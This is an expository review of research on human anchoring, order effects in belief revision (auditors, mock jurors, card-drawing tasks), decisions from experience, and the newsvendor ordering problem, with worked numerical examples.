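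Ioannidis and colleagues had 316 people in Amsterdam generate a random price by rolling a ten-sided die twice in front of an experimenter. For example, a six and then a four gave a price of 6.40 euros. Participants said whether they would sell a bottle of wine, which had cost the researchers 6 or 7.50 euros, at that price. They then named the lowest price they would accept, with a real chance of having to sell.

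Participants with anchors in the upper half asked for 6.07 euros on average, and those in the lower half asked for 5.79. Asking prices rose by about 2 cents for each extra euro in the anchor, with a confidence interval from −10 to 14 cents. Even the top of that interval is below the 19 to 26 cents per dollar that Yoon and colleagues found. The anchors ranged from 0 to 9.90 euros, a suitable range for influencing prices that averaged about 6 euros.

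After this step, the participants traded wine with each other in small markets, and their prices moved closer to those of the people they traded with. The average distance from the rest of the group fell from 2.06 to 1.64 euros. Ioannidis and colleagues wanted to test whether trading would remove anchoring, but they found no anchoring before trading.

Ioannidis and colleagues searched the 1,493 papers that cited Ariely and colleagues for experiments with real payoffs and compared 19 studies. Anchoring was substantial where people could have taken the number for a hint and practically absent where the number was plainly random. But the plainly random group contains only Ioannidis and colleagues' own experiment and three sets of results from Fudenberg and colleagues, and it's debatable which experiments belong in it. Ioannidis and colleagues classed the work by Yoon and his co-authors as doubtful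 because the instructions did not rule out a link between the random number and the true price.

That objection fits the third study by Yoon and colleagues, in which each product had its own deck of prices, based on what earlier students had offered. A student who drew 63 dollars for a vacuum cleaner and 5 for an art book could reasonably conclude that the cards were related to the products. The objection fits the first study less well, because all the products shared one ordinary deck and the cards still had about the same effect as social security numbers. Price anchoring therefore seems weaker when the anchor is plainly random, but the evidence that the effect disappears entirely comes from two research teams.

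### How small studies exaggerate

The early experiments on prices were small, and small studies tend to have low statistical power. Power is the probability that a study gets a significant result when an effect of a given size really exists. Low power makes researchers miss real effects and tends to exaggerate the effects they report.

Suppose a high anchor raises bids by 10 per cent, and a small study measures this with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 8 percentage points. To count as significant, an estimate has to be about twice the standard error, here at least 15.7 per cent. A study that correctly estimated the effect at 10 per cent would therefore report no significant result, and any study that reported a significant increase must have overestimated the effect.

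| | Small study | Nine times as many participants |
|---|---|---|
| True rise in bids | 10% | 10% |
| Standard error | 8 points | 2.7 points |
| Smallest significant estimate | 15.7% | 5.2% |
| Power | 24% | 96% |
| Average significant estimate | 20.4% | 10.2% |

If journals print only significant results, a reader of the small studies will think anchors have twice their real effect, even if every researcher analysed the data correctly.

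Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, estimate that designs in the anchoring literature, including replications, routinely have less than 30 per cent power. To test how low power can affect a result, they repeated a study that had reported a 31 per cent increase in participants' bids. According to FORRT's *A field experiment to estimate the effects of anchoring and framing*, the original study examined residents' willingness to buy technologies for managing water runoff.

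The original design had a statistical power of 46 per cent. Li and colleagues raised it to 96 per cent, which they calculated cut the average exaggeration of a significant result by a factor of seven. In their higher-powered design, the anchor raised bids by 3.4 per cent, with a confidence interval from −3.4 to 10 per cent.

The new interval rules out an effect near 31 per cent but does not show that the effect is zero. A study built to detect large effects can miss small ones. If the true effect is 3.4 per cent, a repeat with the same precision would reach statistical significance only about one time in six.

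### Paying what you want

Large samples of real purchases are rare in anchoring research. The main exception is *Anchoring in payment* (Jung, Perfecto and Nelson, 2016). Its studies used pay-what-you-want pricing, in which buyers choose their own price, and varied the amounts that buyers saw before they paid. Sixteen field studies covered 21,997 people, and another four studies asked 3,174 people about hypothetical payments.

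Anchors changed real payments, but usually not by much. In the 14 field results that Ioannidis and colleagues included in their comparison, people who saw the higher anchor paid about 13 per cent more than those who saw the lower one, an effect size of 0.14. Detecting an effect that small with 80 per cent power takes about 800 people in each group, compared with about 25 for an effect of 0.825, the average over fifty years. Most laboratory experiments on prices had fewer than 220 participants in total, so they would probably have missed effects as small as those in the field.

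The share of payments that lies between two anchors, which Jung and colleagues call the percentile rank gap, predicted their effect much better than the gap in dollars, which was a poor predictor. Suppose most people pay between 1 and 3 dollars for a doughnut. Suggested prices of 10 and 50 dollars should have about the same effect, even though they are 40 dollars apart, because almost nobody pays an amount between them. Suggested prices of 1 and 3 dollars should differ more in their effect, because most buyers pay an amount between them.

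The same pattern appears in the first study by Yoon and colleagues. For Belgian chocolates, 25 dollars was at the 91st percentile of the offers and 75 dollars at the 99th, a gap of 8 points. For the keyboard, the same two prices were at the 24th and 91st percentiles, a gap of 67 points. The correlation between anchor and offer was 0.12 for the chocolates and 0.26 for the keyboard. The experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues had the smallest average gaps of the experiments compared, which may explain a small part of its weak result.

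Two anchors change real payments only if they are far apart within the range of what people already pay, so no fixed dollar difference between them guarantees an effect.

Low anchors also had more influence than high ones. NYU Stern's *Dollars to Doughnuts, Anchoring with Real Money Makes a Difference* describes a doughnut stand at the University of California, Berkeley, that alternated three signs at random. One invited people to pay what they wanted, and the others said "$1 or pay what you want" and "$3 or pay what you want". Among 393 buyers, the $1 sign changed what people paid, but payments under the $3 sign did not differ from those with no suggested amount. Across the studies, low anchors tended to pull the average payment down.

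Payments were unaffected by several techniques that should strengthen anchoring, including using precise amounts and telling people what others pay or ought to pay. But in the four hypothetical studies, anchoring was as large and reliable as earlier research had suggested, and the patterns from the field disappeared. An experimenter who asked only hypothetical questions would therefore have overestimated the effect on actual payments.

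### Why estimates and payments differ

Buyers usually know more about prices, such as the cost of a doughnut, than participants know about the quantities in factual questions, such as the height of the tallest redwood. Under the noise account described earlier, an anchor has less effect on a person whose range of plausible answers is narrow. The comparison by Ioannidis and colleagues supports this, because anchors that people could take for a hint affected prices for unfamiliar things, such as listening to unpleasant sounds, more than prices for familiar goods. In the third study by Yoon and colleagues, though, remembering past prices did not protect students from anchoring, so any benefit of familiarity probably requires more than a reminder.

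Experiments on factual questions also tend to use anchors that have strong effects. Jacowitz and Kahneman, for example, set their low and high anchors 70 percentile points apart. Suggested prices and social security numbers often leave a much smaller gap. Part of the difference in anchoring between factual estimates and payments therefore comes from where researchers put the anchors.

Money also affects anchoring, but the evidence on how is mixed. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, paying people for accuracy hardly changed their factual estimates. A bonus for accuracy is of little use to people who don't know the answer, but buyers who can choose the price know they can keep more money by paying less. This could explain why low anchors were more effective than high ones in the field, since a low anchor makes a small payment seem acceptable, while following a high one means giving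 up more money. Jung and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

Laboratory purchases fall somewhere between the two. Students in the studies by Yoon and colleagues made binding offers, but only a few randomly chosen winners had to honour them, using 80 dollars from the experimenters. The students' anchoring indices of 0.19 to 0.26 are close to the 0.23 that Bahník found for estimates of size after a spin of the slot machine. Effects were much weaker among people in Amsterdam who had rolled the die themselves and among customers spending their own money.

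## How the order of evidence changes a belief

The experiments on estimates and prices usually gave people one number and then asked one question, but at work evidence often arrives in pieces. An auditor may read a bank's letter on Monday and a list of unpaid invoices on Thursday, and will have formed some opinion of the company in between. Much of the research on whether the order of evidence sways professionals tests Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's 1992 belief-adjustment model, which predicts when order will matter and in which direction.

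### The belief-adjustment model

The model treats a belief as a number S between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a company will survive the year. Each item of evidence has a value s between −1 and 1, negative if it counts against the belief and positive if it supports it. The current belief serves as an anchor. The person adjusts it for the new item, and the result becomes the anchor for the next one. The size of the adjustment depends on the sign of the item:

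negative item: new S = S + α × S × s

positive item: new S = S + β × (1 − S) × s

The numbers α and β, both between 0 and 1, measure how sensitive a person is to negative and positive evidence, respectively. Someone with α = 0 ignores all negative evidence.

Bad news lowers a strong belief more than a weak one because the formula for negative items multiplies by S, the current belief. With α = 1, an item of −0.6 lowers a belief of 0.8 by 0.48 but a belief of 0.2 by only 0.12. Good news raises a weak belief more than a strong one. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect.

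Suppose a person starts at S = 0.5, has α = β = 1, and receives one item of +0.6 and one of −0.6. If the positive item comes first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and then falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. If the negative item comes first, the belief falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2 and then rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. In both cases the final belief favours the later item, which is a recency effect. The gap between the two final beliefs always equals α × β × the product of the two strengths, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so it grows with the strength of the evidence and doesn't depend on the starting belief.

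When all the evidence points the same way, the model predicts no order effect. Items of +0.6 and +0.2 take the belief from 0.5 to 0.84 in either order. A positive item closes a share of the distance between the belief and 1, and a negative item closes a share of the distance between the belief and 0. If every item is positive, each one multiplies the remaining distance to 1 by a fixed factor, so the order doesn't matter. If two items pull in opposite directions, the first increases the distance that the second acts on, so the second moves the belief further than it would have if it had come first.

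Hogarth and Einhorn use a different version for tasks in which people estimate a quantity. People compare each item with their current belief, so the formulas contain the difference between the item's value and that belief in place of s. Suppose an employer rates an applicant at 0.5 and then reads two references, one worth 0.9 and one worth 0.6. With α = β = 1, the rating ends at about 0.71 if the stronger reference comes last and 0.63 if the weaker one does. In this version, order can matter even when all the evidence is better than the initial opinion, because the weaker reference lowers the rating when it follows the stronger one.

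### One judgement at the end or one after each item

The example assumes that the person updates after every item. In experiments this is called step-by-step responding, where participants give an opinion after each piece of evidence. In end-of-sequence responding, they give one opinion after seeing all the evidence. A person who weighs +0.6 and −0.6 together at the end can stay at 0.5 whatever the order, because the two cancel out.

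Hogarth and Einhorn also predicted order effects when people give a judgement only at the end of a sequence. They expected primacy in short, simple tasks, because the earliest evidence shapes people's initial impression and a single adjustment for everything else tends to be too small. In complex tasks, people find it hard to hold all the evidence in mind until the end, so they update as they go even when not asked to, which produces recency. In long series, people become less sensitive to new items as they tire or lose interest, which favours primacy.

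| Evidence | Opinion after each item | One opinion at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Mixed, short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Consistent, short and simple | No order effect | Primacy |
| Consistent, short and complex | No order effect | No order effect |
| Long series | Tends to primacy | Tends to primacy |

The table covers judgements about whether something is true, not estimates of a quantity. The model is hard to refute with end-of-sequence judgements because it sets no fixed point at which a task becomes complex. A researcher can explain recency afterwards by calling the task complex, or primacy by calling it simple. Step-by-step judgements of short series provide a stricter test, because the model predicts recency for mixed evidence and no order effect for consistent evidence.

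How often information arrives may matter in a similar way. Kieren, Mertes and Weber (2024), in *Information Partitioning, Learning, and Beliefs*, gave people the same information in small, frequent pieces or in larger, less frequent ones. People who saw the small pieces formed beliefs that were less accurate and too sensitive to the latest signals, and they remembered the information less well.

### Tests on auditors

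Auditors suit the model because much of their work is collecting evidence and revising an opinion. Ashton and Ashton found results consistent with the model, but in simplified settings. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990), in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, later ran four experiments with 251 experienced auditors, using detailed audit cases.

One experiment used only positive evidence and another only negative evidence. Order made no significant difference in either, as the model predicts. The other two used mixed evidence, presented in two or four pieces. In both, auditors who gave an opinion after each piece showed recency. When auditors gave a single opinion at the end, order had a significant effect in only one of the two experiments. The model can explain both results only if the task in that experiment was hard enough to make auditors update their beliefs as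 they went.

Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, also found recency in both response modes. They asked 253 experienced auditors from a large firm in Germany to assess whether a company could stay in business, a judgement for which auditors must weigh favourable and unfavourable facts. In one experiment the auditors revised their opinion after each piece of evidence, as they would when collecting it. In the other they did a complex task in which they could consider all the evidence together, as they would when reviewing a colleague's file. The auditors were also more sensitive to negative evidence, which in the model means that α is larger than β.

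Koch and colleagues tested whether sceptical auditors are less prone to recency. They measured scepticism with a 30-item questionnaire covering traits such as a questioning mind and a readiness to suspend judgement. When evidence came piece by piece, auditors who scored higher on the parts about examining evidence gave less excess weight to items that contradicted their current view. When the evidence came all at once, more sceptical auditors put in more mental effort, which reduced recency. The researchers measured scepticism rather than assigning it, so the link may not be causal.

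Experience does not seem to protect professionals from order effects. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts studied ambiguous tax questions and found that the order of the information affected experienced tax professionals but not inexperienced ones. Only the inexperienced ones responded to what the client wanted.

Training hasn't removed order effects. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993) taught participants to understand the task and assess the evidence, but still found recency when the evidence was mixed. In three experiments reported in *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), people classified planes as hostile or commercial from their route and identification signal. They learned from feedback on many trials how well each clue predicted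 the answer, but order effects still appeared.

In their 1993 experiments, Tubbs and colleagues also found that the recency effect was larger the further apart two items were in value, whether or not the items pointed the same way. Two favourable items, one strong and one weak, could therefore produce recency. The model does not predict this, because the participants were judging whether something was true, and for such judgements it predicts no order effect when the evidence is consistent. The participants seem to have behaved more like the employer with the two references, who is disappointed by weak praise after strong praise.

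Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005), in *Belief Revision in Accounting*, reviewed studies of the belief-adjustment model in auditing, tax and financial accounting and found mixed results. Most of the studies varied one condition at a time, so they could not show how conditions such as experience, task complexity and response mode interact, even though the model's predictions depend on those interactions.

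### Tests on legal cases

Research on mock jurors is even more divided. Some early experiments found that evidence presented first influenced verdicts more, while others, including a series on alibis, eyewitnesses and forensic evidence, found that evidence presented last did. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado suspected that response mode explained part of the disagreement.

In one experiment, 159 participants read a summary of a criminal case, loosely based on the British trial of Sally Clark, with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. About half gave the probability of guilt after each piece, and the rest gave it after each set of four. The participants who judged after each piece ended at 67 per cent on average if the prosecution evidence came last and 48 per cent if the defence evidence did. They also gave more guilty verdicts when the prosecution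 evidence came last. Order made no significant difference among those who judged after each set.

In a further study, 93 people judged the first set of evidence piece by piece and the second set as a whole. The final probabilities were 60.7 per cent with the prosecution last and 55.4 per cent with the defence last. The difference was not significant, but the study was small. Its test statistic implies a confidence interval for the difference of about −4 to 15 points, which excludes an effect as large as the 19 points found among step-by-step judges but not one half that size.

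One explanation is that jurors who judge the evidence as a whole don't add up separate items. Under Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model, they build a coherent account of what happened and choose the verdict that fits it. The order in which the two sides present their evidence need not change which account is most coherent. Qiao and Lagnado's case was fairly complex, with eight pieces of evidence, so the belief-adjustment model should have predicted recency in both modes.

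Participants also stated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. From these answers the researchers calculated what each person should have believed under Bayes' rule. Step-by-step judgements were close to the calculated values at every stage, although the order of the evidence affected them. If people combined the evidence roughly correctly, the order must have affected how strong the evidence looked to them. Judging the whole set at once removed the order effect, but those judgements were further from the calculated values. In the first study, participants who judged the set after seeing the prosecution evidence and then the defence evidence put guilt at 50 per cent on average, against a calculated 63.

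End-of-sequence judgement often weakens recency and sometimes removes it, but it isn't reliable. It worked in Qiao and Lagnado's experiments and in one of the 1990 auditor experiments, but failed in the other auditor experiment and in the German study. Other researchers have found that the last witness's evidence can sway mock jurors who give a single verdict.

### When a streak is broken

In all these experiments, researchers had to decide how strong each piece of evidence was or rely on participants' own assessments. Economists avoid this by using signals of known strength. Kieren, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2021), in *Can Agents Add and Subtract When Forming Beliefs?*, told participants that a share was either good or bad. At each price change, a good share had a 70 per cent chance of rising and a 30 per cent chance of falling, and the chances were reversed for a bad share. Participants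 watched six price changes and, after each one, estimated the probability that the share was good.

A rise and a fall are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, so they should cancel out. A person who sees three rises and then a fall should return to the belief they held after two rises. This test works even for people whose beliefs are too high or too low throughout, because it compares the sizes of two changes in the same person's belief.

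The researchers recruited 2,061 people for four online experiments and analysed the 1,482 whose answers stayed within 50 points of the correct probability. In each price path, five changes went in one direction and one went in the other. A fall that interrupted a run of rises lowered beliefs by 13.71 points on average, while the rise just before it had raised them by only 3.00 points. The correct change was about 7.7 points in both cases, so people underreacted to the last signal in the run and overreacted to the one that broke it. The pattern was similar when a rise interrupted a run of falls.

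The overreaction occurred only after a run of at least two signals, and longer runs hardly changed it. Participants did not overreact when signals alternated from the start. The overreaction was also short-lived. When the next signal agreed with the original run, participants recovered about 12 of the nearly 16 points they had lost.

Participants might have overreacted because they took the fall as a sign that the trend had turned. To test this, Kieren and colleagues showed another 604 people the whole price path in advance, then asked them what probability was justified at each stage. This group overreacted almost as strongly, even though they knew what was coming.

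The researchers prefer an explanation based on attention. People treat a signal that fits the pattern as confirmation that their belief is good enough and spend little time on it, while a signal that breaks the pattern makes them reconsider. In a version with 254 participants, people took 9.6 seconds on average to respond to a confirming signal and 14.5 seconds to a conflicting one. Those who took longest over the conflicting signal overreacted most. More effort therefore went with more recency here, but with less recency among the German auditors. This may be because the auditors had all the evidence in front of them and could use the effort to weigh it together, whereas extra seconds spent on one price change may only lead people to give it more weight. Neither study assigned people to make more effort, so this explanation remains a guess.

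Kieren and colleagues also studied how the share prices of about 1,450 US companies reacted to earnings surprises, the differences between announced profits and analysts' forecasts, from 2009 to 2020. Prices moved more when a surprise went against the direction of the previous two than when it continued it. This matches the experiments, but a reversal in profits may also be more informative than a continuation. A company's successive surprises, unlike the price changes in the experiment, aren't independent draws from a fixed process. After good news, prices kept drifting upwards, and the drift was stronger if the surprise continued a run, so investors seem to have underreacted to repeated good news. After bad news there was no clear drift.

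### The same evidence in several orders

Averages like these do not show whether everyone overreacts a little or a few people overreact a lot. Sarnoff (2025) answered this in *The Structure of Sequential Updating* by giving each person the same evidence in several orders. A wheel picked one of two decks of cards, one mostly blue and the other mostly orange. Participants drew four cards from the chosen deck, returning each one before the next draw, and after each draw they estimated the probability that each deck had been picked. All the cards drawn so far stayed on screen, so participants did not need to remember them. More accurate answers earned more money.

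In one version of the task, 60 per cent of the cards in the mostly blue deck were blue. After two blue cards and one orange, the correct probability that the cards came from that deck is 60 per cent, whatever their order. If its sensitivity is set so that one blue card correctly raises a belief from 50 to 60 per cent, the belief-adjustment model predicts that the final belief falls gradually as the orange card moves later in the sequence.

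| Order of cards | Correct | Belief-adjustment model | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, blue, blue | 60.0 | 61.6 | 62.8 |
| Blue, orange, blue | 60.0 | 58.4 | 62.6 |
| Blue, blue, orange | 60.0 | 54.4 | 53.8 |

The model predicts the last row correctly but misses the pattern. Participants' answers depended on whether the orange card came last, and hardly at all on whether it came first or second. The same happened with three blue cards and an orange one. Average answers were about 10 points lower when the orange card came last and differed by only a point between the other two orders.

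Few participants showed an effect close to that average. Grouped statistically by their answers, 33 of the 47 showed no order effect and 14 (30 per cent) showed a very large one. This minority gave answers 38 points lower when the orange card came last than when the same cards came in another order, and often favoured the orange deck although most of the cards were blue. After one more blue card, their answers were back in line with everyone else's. In a version with 80 per cent of the cards in the majority colour, 23 per cent of participants showed the large effect, and the gap was 57 points. People who overreacted after three cards also tended to do so after four, so overreacting seems to be a fairly stable trait, at least within one session.

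The groups are small, and Sarnoff excluded a quarter of the 240 people recruited for all versions of the task because they made too many basic mistakes, such as updating in the wrong direction. The exact shares may therefore differ in other samples. But the result means that a 10-point recency effect among auditors or mock jurors in the earlier experiments could come from a slight bias in all of them or a severe one in a quarter of them. Most of those experiments could not show which, because each person saw only one order.

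### Whether the last belief is enough

Every version of the updating rule so far calculates the new belief from only the old belief and the new item of evidence, so the old belief has to summarise all the earlier evidence. It does so for a person who follows Bayes' rule. For example, an auditor who is 70 per cent sure that a company is sound should respond to the next document in the same way whether the 70 per cent came from ten documents or from a colleague's note.

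Sarnoff tested this with a separate task. The same participants started from a probability shown on the wheel, such as 65 per cent, and said how they would respond to a single card of each colour. Almost every answer in the four-card task had a match in the separate task, where the same person started from the same probability and saw the same card. If the last belief summarised everything, the two answers should agree, even for people who respond to cards badly.

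Participants formed more extreme beliefs when they drew cards one by one than when they answered matching single-card problems. With three blue cards and one orange, and a blue card last, they reached 72 per cent on average in the sequence and 65 per cent in the single-card problems, and the correct answer was 69. With the more informative decks they reached 88 and 74 per cent, and the correct answer was 94. The beliefs formed in sequence were no less accurate, and with the more informative decks they were much closer to the correct answer.

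Both groups failed the test. People without an order effect gave more extreme answers in the sequence than on the single problems. People with an order effect overreacted to a conflicting last card only when it followed cards they had drawn themselves. When they got the same starting probability and the same card as a single problem, their answers were 19 points higher. A rule that depends only on the current belief and the new item can't explain their recency effect, because it would have produced the effect in both tasks.

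Sarnoff also gave another group an equally informative starting probability instead of the first card, then showed them the same remaining cards. People who had seen the card itself ended with more extreme beliefs, usually by 4 or 5 points when the last card was in the majority colour, so the same evidence had less influence when presented as a number.

A possible reason is that people look back over all the cards and judge them as a set. Two blue cards are exactly as strong evidence as three blue cards and an orange one, but people who showed no order effect gave answers about 7 points higher after the longer sequence. When there were two cards of each colour, nearly all of them said 50 per cent. They seem to cancel out equal numbers correctly but otherwise treat more cards as stronger evidence.

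Kieren's results on broken streaks are consistent with this. The belief-adjustment model explains the overreaction to the signal that breaks the streak quite well. For a person with a sensitivity of 0.2, a rise that takes the belief from 75 to 80 per cent adds 5 points, and a fall then subtracts 16. The model predicts that another rise will restore only about 7 points, but participants recovered about 12, as if they had counted the signals and noticed that only one went against the rest.

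The updating rule can describe how much weight people give each item on average, but it needs more information about the past than the last belief contains. Sarnoff fitted several versions of a common statistical form of the rule, which weights the old belief and the new evidence on the log-odds scale. In 11 of 12 sequences, the basic version underestimated the share of people who gave the most common answer by at least 10 percentage points. Adding a separate weight for conflicting signals helped only a little. Beliefs also seem to depend on how many signals people have seen and whether the latest one breaks a run.

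How far this applies outside the experiment may depend on whether people can review the earlier evidence. Sarnoff's participants could count the cards again, as an auditor can reread a file. A manager who remembers being fairly impressed by an employee, but not why, has little to work from except that last belief, so the simple rule may describe that manager better. Where a record exists, Sarnoff's results suggest that a manager with the same opinion of a new recruit and of someone employed for a year will respond differently when each does the same good work.

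## Repeated choices with feedback

The auditors and mock jurors in the order experiments never found out whether their judgements were right, but a shopkeeper who orders stock every week soon does. These results might correct both biases, because a shopkeeper anchored on an old figure would notice unsold stock or empty shelves, and one who overreacted to a busy week would see the next week contradict it. But a shopkeeper prone to recency will also give too much weight to each result, because it is the latest piece of information.

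### Learning about risks from experience

Most studies of risky choice describe the gambles to participants. In one problem, people choose between 3 dollars for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4 dollars. The gamble is worth 3.20 dollars on average, but only 20 per cent of participants chose it in a 1979 study by Kahneman and Tversky. Greg Barron and Ido Erev (2003) offered the same two options as buttons, without describing them. Participants learned the odds by pressing the buttons repeatedly and seeing what each press paid. Across the trials, 63 per cent chose the gamble.

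Unlike the earlier participants, Barron and Erev's learned from experience and chose many times. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) separated these two differences in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. Half of their 100 students read descriptions of gambles. The other half could try each button as often as they liked without winning or losing anything, and then made a single choice for real money.

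| Option with the higher average | Other option | Chose the first, from description | Chose the first, from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
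| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

The students who learned from experience chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were. Someone who disregards the rare outcome will like the gamble in the first row, where that outcome is winning nothing, but will see no reason to choose the option with the rare prize of 32 in the last row. The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and only the gap in the second row was small enough to be due to chance. The choices from experience were close to those in Barron and Erev's study, so people can underweight rare events without making repeated choices.

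People who read a description tend to make the opposite mistake and give rare outcomes too much weight. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain some disagreements between doctors and parents about vaccines. Parents may read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a vaccination. A doctor who has given 1,000 of these vaccinations has a 93 per cent chance of never having seen such a seizure.

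Part of the explanation is that people look at very little evidence. The median student tried the buttons 15 times per problem, about seven times each. Someone who makes seven tries of a button with a 10 per cent chance of paying 32 has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the prize, and 18 of the 25 students never saw it. Even in larger samples, people are more likely to see a rare outcome too seldom than too often. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10 per cent chance of a prize, about 392 will see the prize less often than the expected two times and 323 will see it more often.

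Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half and used the average payoffs in each half to predict the final choice. The earlier draws predicted 59 per cent of choices and the later ones 75 per cent. This recency also makes people underweight rare events, even after long experience, because the last few draws seldom include one. Someone who has drawn a thousand times from an option with a 10 per cent chance of 32, but judges it by the last five draws, will find a prize among those five only 41 per cent of the time. On most occasions, the option will therefore look worse than 3 for certain.

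Craig Fox and Liat Hadar (2006) argued that small samples explain the whole gap between description and experience, which would make the gap statistical rather than psychological. Barron and Ursino (2013) disagree, reporting in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* more underweighting than sampling error can explain. The recency result also suggests that sampling error is not the full explanation, because later draws predicted choices better than earlier draws from the same sample.

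Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015) found that the influence of a rare outcome dips soon after it occurs and returns some trials later. They suggest this happens because people rely on past occasions that resemble the present one. Just after a rare loss, a person recalls earlier losses, most of which were followed by an ordinary result, so the risky option looks safe. After a run of ordinary results, the similar occasions include the one just before the loss, and the person becomes wary again. The updating rule with a constant weight w can't produce this pattern, because under that rule an outcome loses influence with every new item.

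### Ordering stock before demand is known

In the newsvendor problem, a seller orders stock for one sales period before knowing demand and cannot reorder. Leftover stock loses money, and demand beyond the order is missed profit. Researchers like the problem because they can compare people's orders with an exact solution.

Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, used two products that each sold for 12 francs, an experimental currency. One cost the seller 3 francs a unit and the other cost 9. Every demand from 1 to 300 units was equally likely, and unsold units were worthless.

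To find the best order, consider whether to add one more unit. For the product that costs 3, the extra unit earns 9 francs if it sells and loses 3 if it doesn't. It is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is above 3/12, or 25 per cent. Demand exceeds 225 a quarter of the time, so the best order is 225. For the product that costs 9, the extra unit earns 3 or loses 9, so the chance of selling it has to be above 75 per cent, and the best order is 75. In general, the seller should order the quantity q at which:

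probability that demand is at most q = (price − cost) / price

Schweitzer and Cachon analysed data from 33 MBA students, who each placed 15 orders for each of two products. The students could look up the possible profits for any order before deciding, and they saw the actual demand and their profit after each round. On average they ordered 177 units of the product that cost 3 and 134 of the one that cost 9. Each average lies between the best order for that product and the mean demand of about 150, a pattern researchers call the pull to the centre.

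With 150 as the anchor and the best order as the new item in the updating rule, the students moved 0.36 of the way to the best order for the product that costs 3 and 0.21 of the way for the one that costs 9. The anchoring indices are therefore 0.64 and 0.79, well above the 0.36 in the wheel experiment. A seller who always placed the students' average orders would lose about 5 per cent of the possible expected profit on the first product and 61 per cent on the second, which has a thin margin.

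The result replicates well. *Replication Report for “Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem”* (Davis and Flicker, 2023) describes repeats at two American universities with 40 students each. Average orders were 196 and 131 at one site and 178 and 135 at the other. *A Meta‐Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments* (Zhang and Siemsen, 2019) found that the pull to the centre was very stable across 24 papers, but the difference in its strength between high-margin and low-margin products varied widely.

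Anchoring isn't the only possible cause. Schweitzer and Cachon showed that fear of losses, dislike of waste and dislike of turning customers away cannot produce the pattern on their own, because each pushes orders for both products in the same direction. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, can explain the pattern when both gains and losses are possible. So in a second experiment, some of the students faced demand between 901 and 1,200, where no order could lose money. Their orders were still pulled to the centre, which prospect theory doesn't predict. But a wish to keep the gap between order and demand small would have the same effect as anchoring, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two.

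Brokesova, Deck and Peliova (2022) found an equivalent pattern in a pricing game with the same mathematics but no inventory, so the cause is probably the structure of the task rather than feelings about unsold goods.

### Chasing the last demand

Recency could also produce the pull to the centre. If the best order is 225, the latest demand is below it three times out of four, so a seller who adjusts towards the latest demand will on average order too little. If the best order is 75, the same habit leads the seller to order too much. Bostian, Holt and Smith (2008), in *Newsvendor “Pull-to-Center” Effect*, built a learning model on this idea. They added a tendency to give more weight to the profits of orders placed than to the profits other orders would have earned, and the model's predictions followed the patterns in their data.

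The average order therefore can't show whether sellers are anchored on mean demand or prone to recency. First orders can help separate the two, since sellers haven't yet seen any demand to chase. In Schweitzer and Cachon's experiment, students' first orders averaged 178 if they started with the cheaper product and 140 if they started with the more expensive one. Recency can't explain these orders, though it may help keep later ones near mean demand.

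Researchers usually look for demand chasing by checking whether people move their orders towards the last demand. The students in Schweitzer and Cachon's experiment knew the range of demand and that every number in it was equally likely, so the last demand gave them no reason to change their orders. They repeated their previous order in 64 per cent of decisions, moved towards the last demand in 25 per cent and moved away from it in 11 per cent. Schweitzer and Cachon called this weak support for chasing.

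Demand chasing, the tendency to adjust orders toward recent demand, may be weaker than earlier researchers thought. In *Newsvendor Demand Chasing Revisited*, Lau and Bearden (2013) simulated sellers whose orders did not depend on past demand and found that the common measures often classified them as demand chasers.

Orders chosen at random can appear to chase demand. If a seller ignores demand and picks each order at random between 1 and 300, the last order, the last demand and the next order are three independent draws from the same range. The next order moves towards the last demand whenever the last order was the lowest or highest of the three, which happens two times out of three. A researcher would therefore count twice as many moves towards demand as away from it. In Schweitzer and Cachon's experiment, the ratio was 228 to 102, or 2.2 to 1. Real orders vary less than demand, which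 lowers the ratio expected by chance, so some of the observed pattern may still be demand chasing.

Fitting the updating rule to such data, with the last demand as the new item, can go wrong in the same way. It gives a w of 0.5 for the random seller, even though demand has no influence on that seller's orders. Lau and Bearden propose instead measuring the correlation between each order and the previous demand, which would be zero for this seller. Kirshner and Moritz (2020), in *Comment on "Newsvendor Demand Chasing Revisited"*, reply that the false positives come from correlation between a person's successive orders (autocorrelation), and recommend keeping regressions based on partial adjustment.

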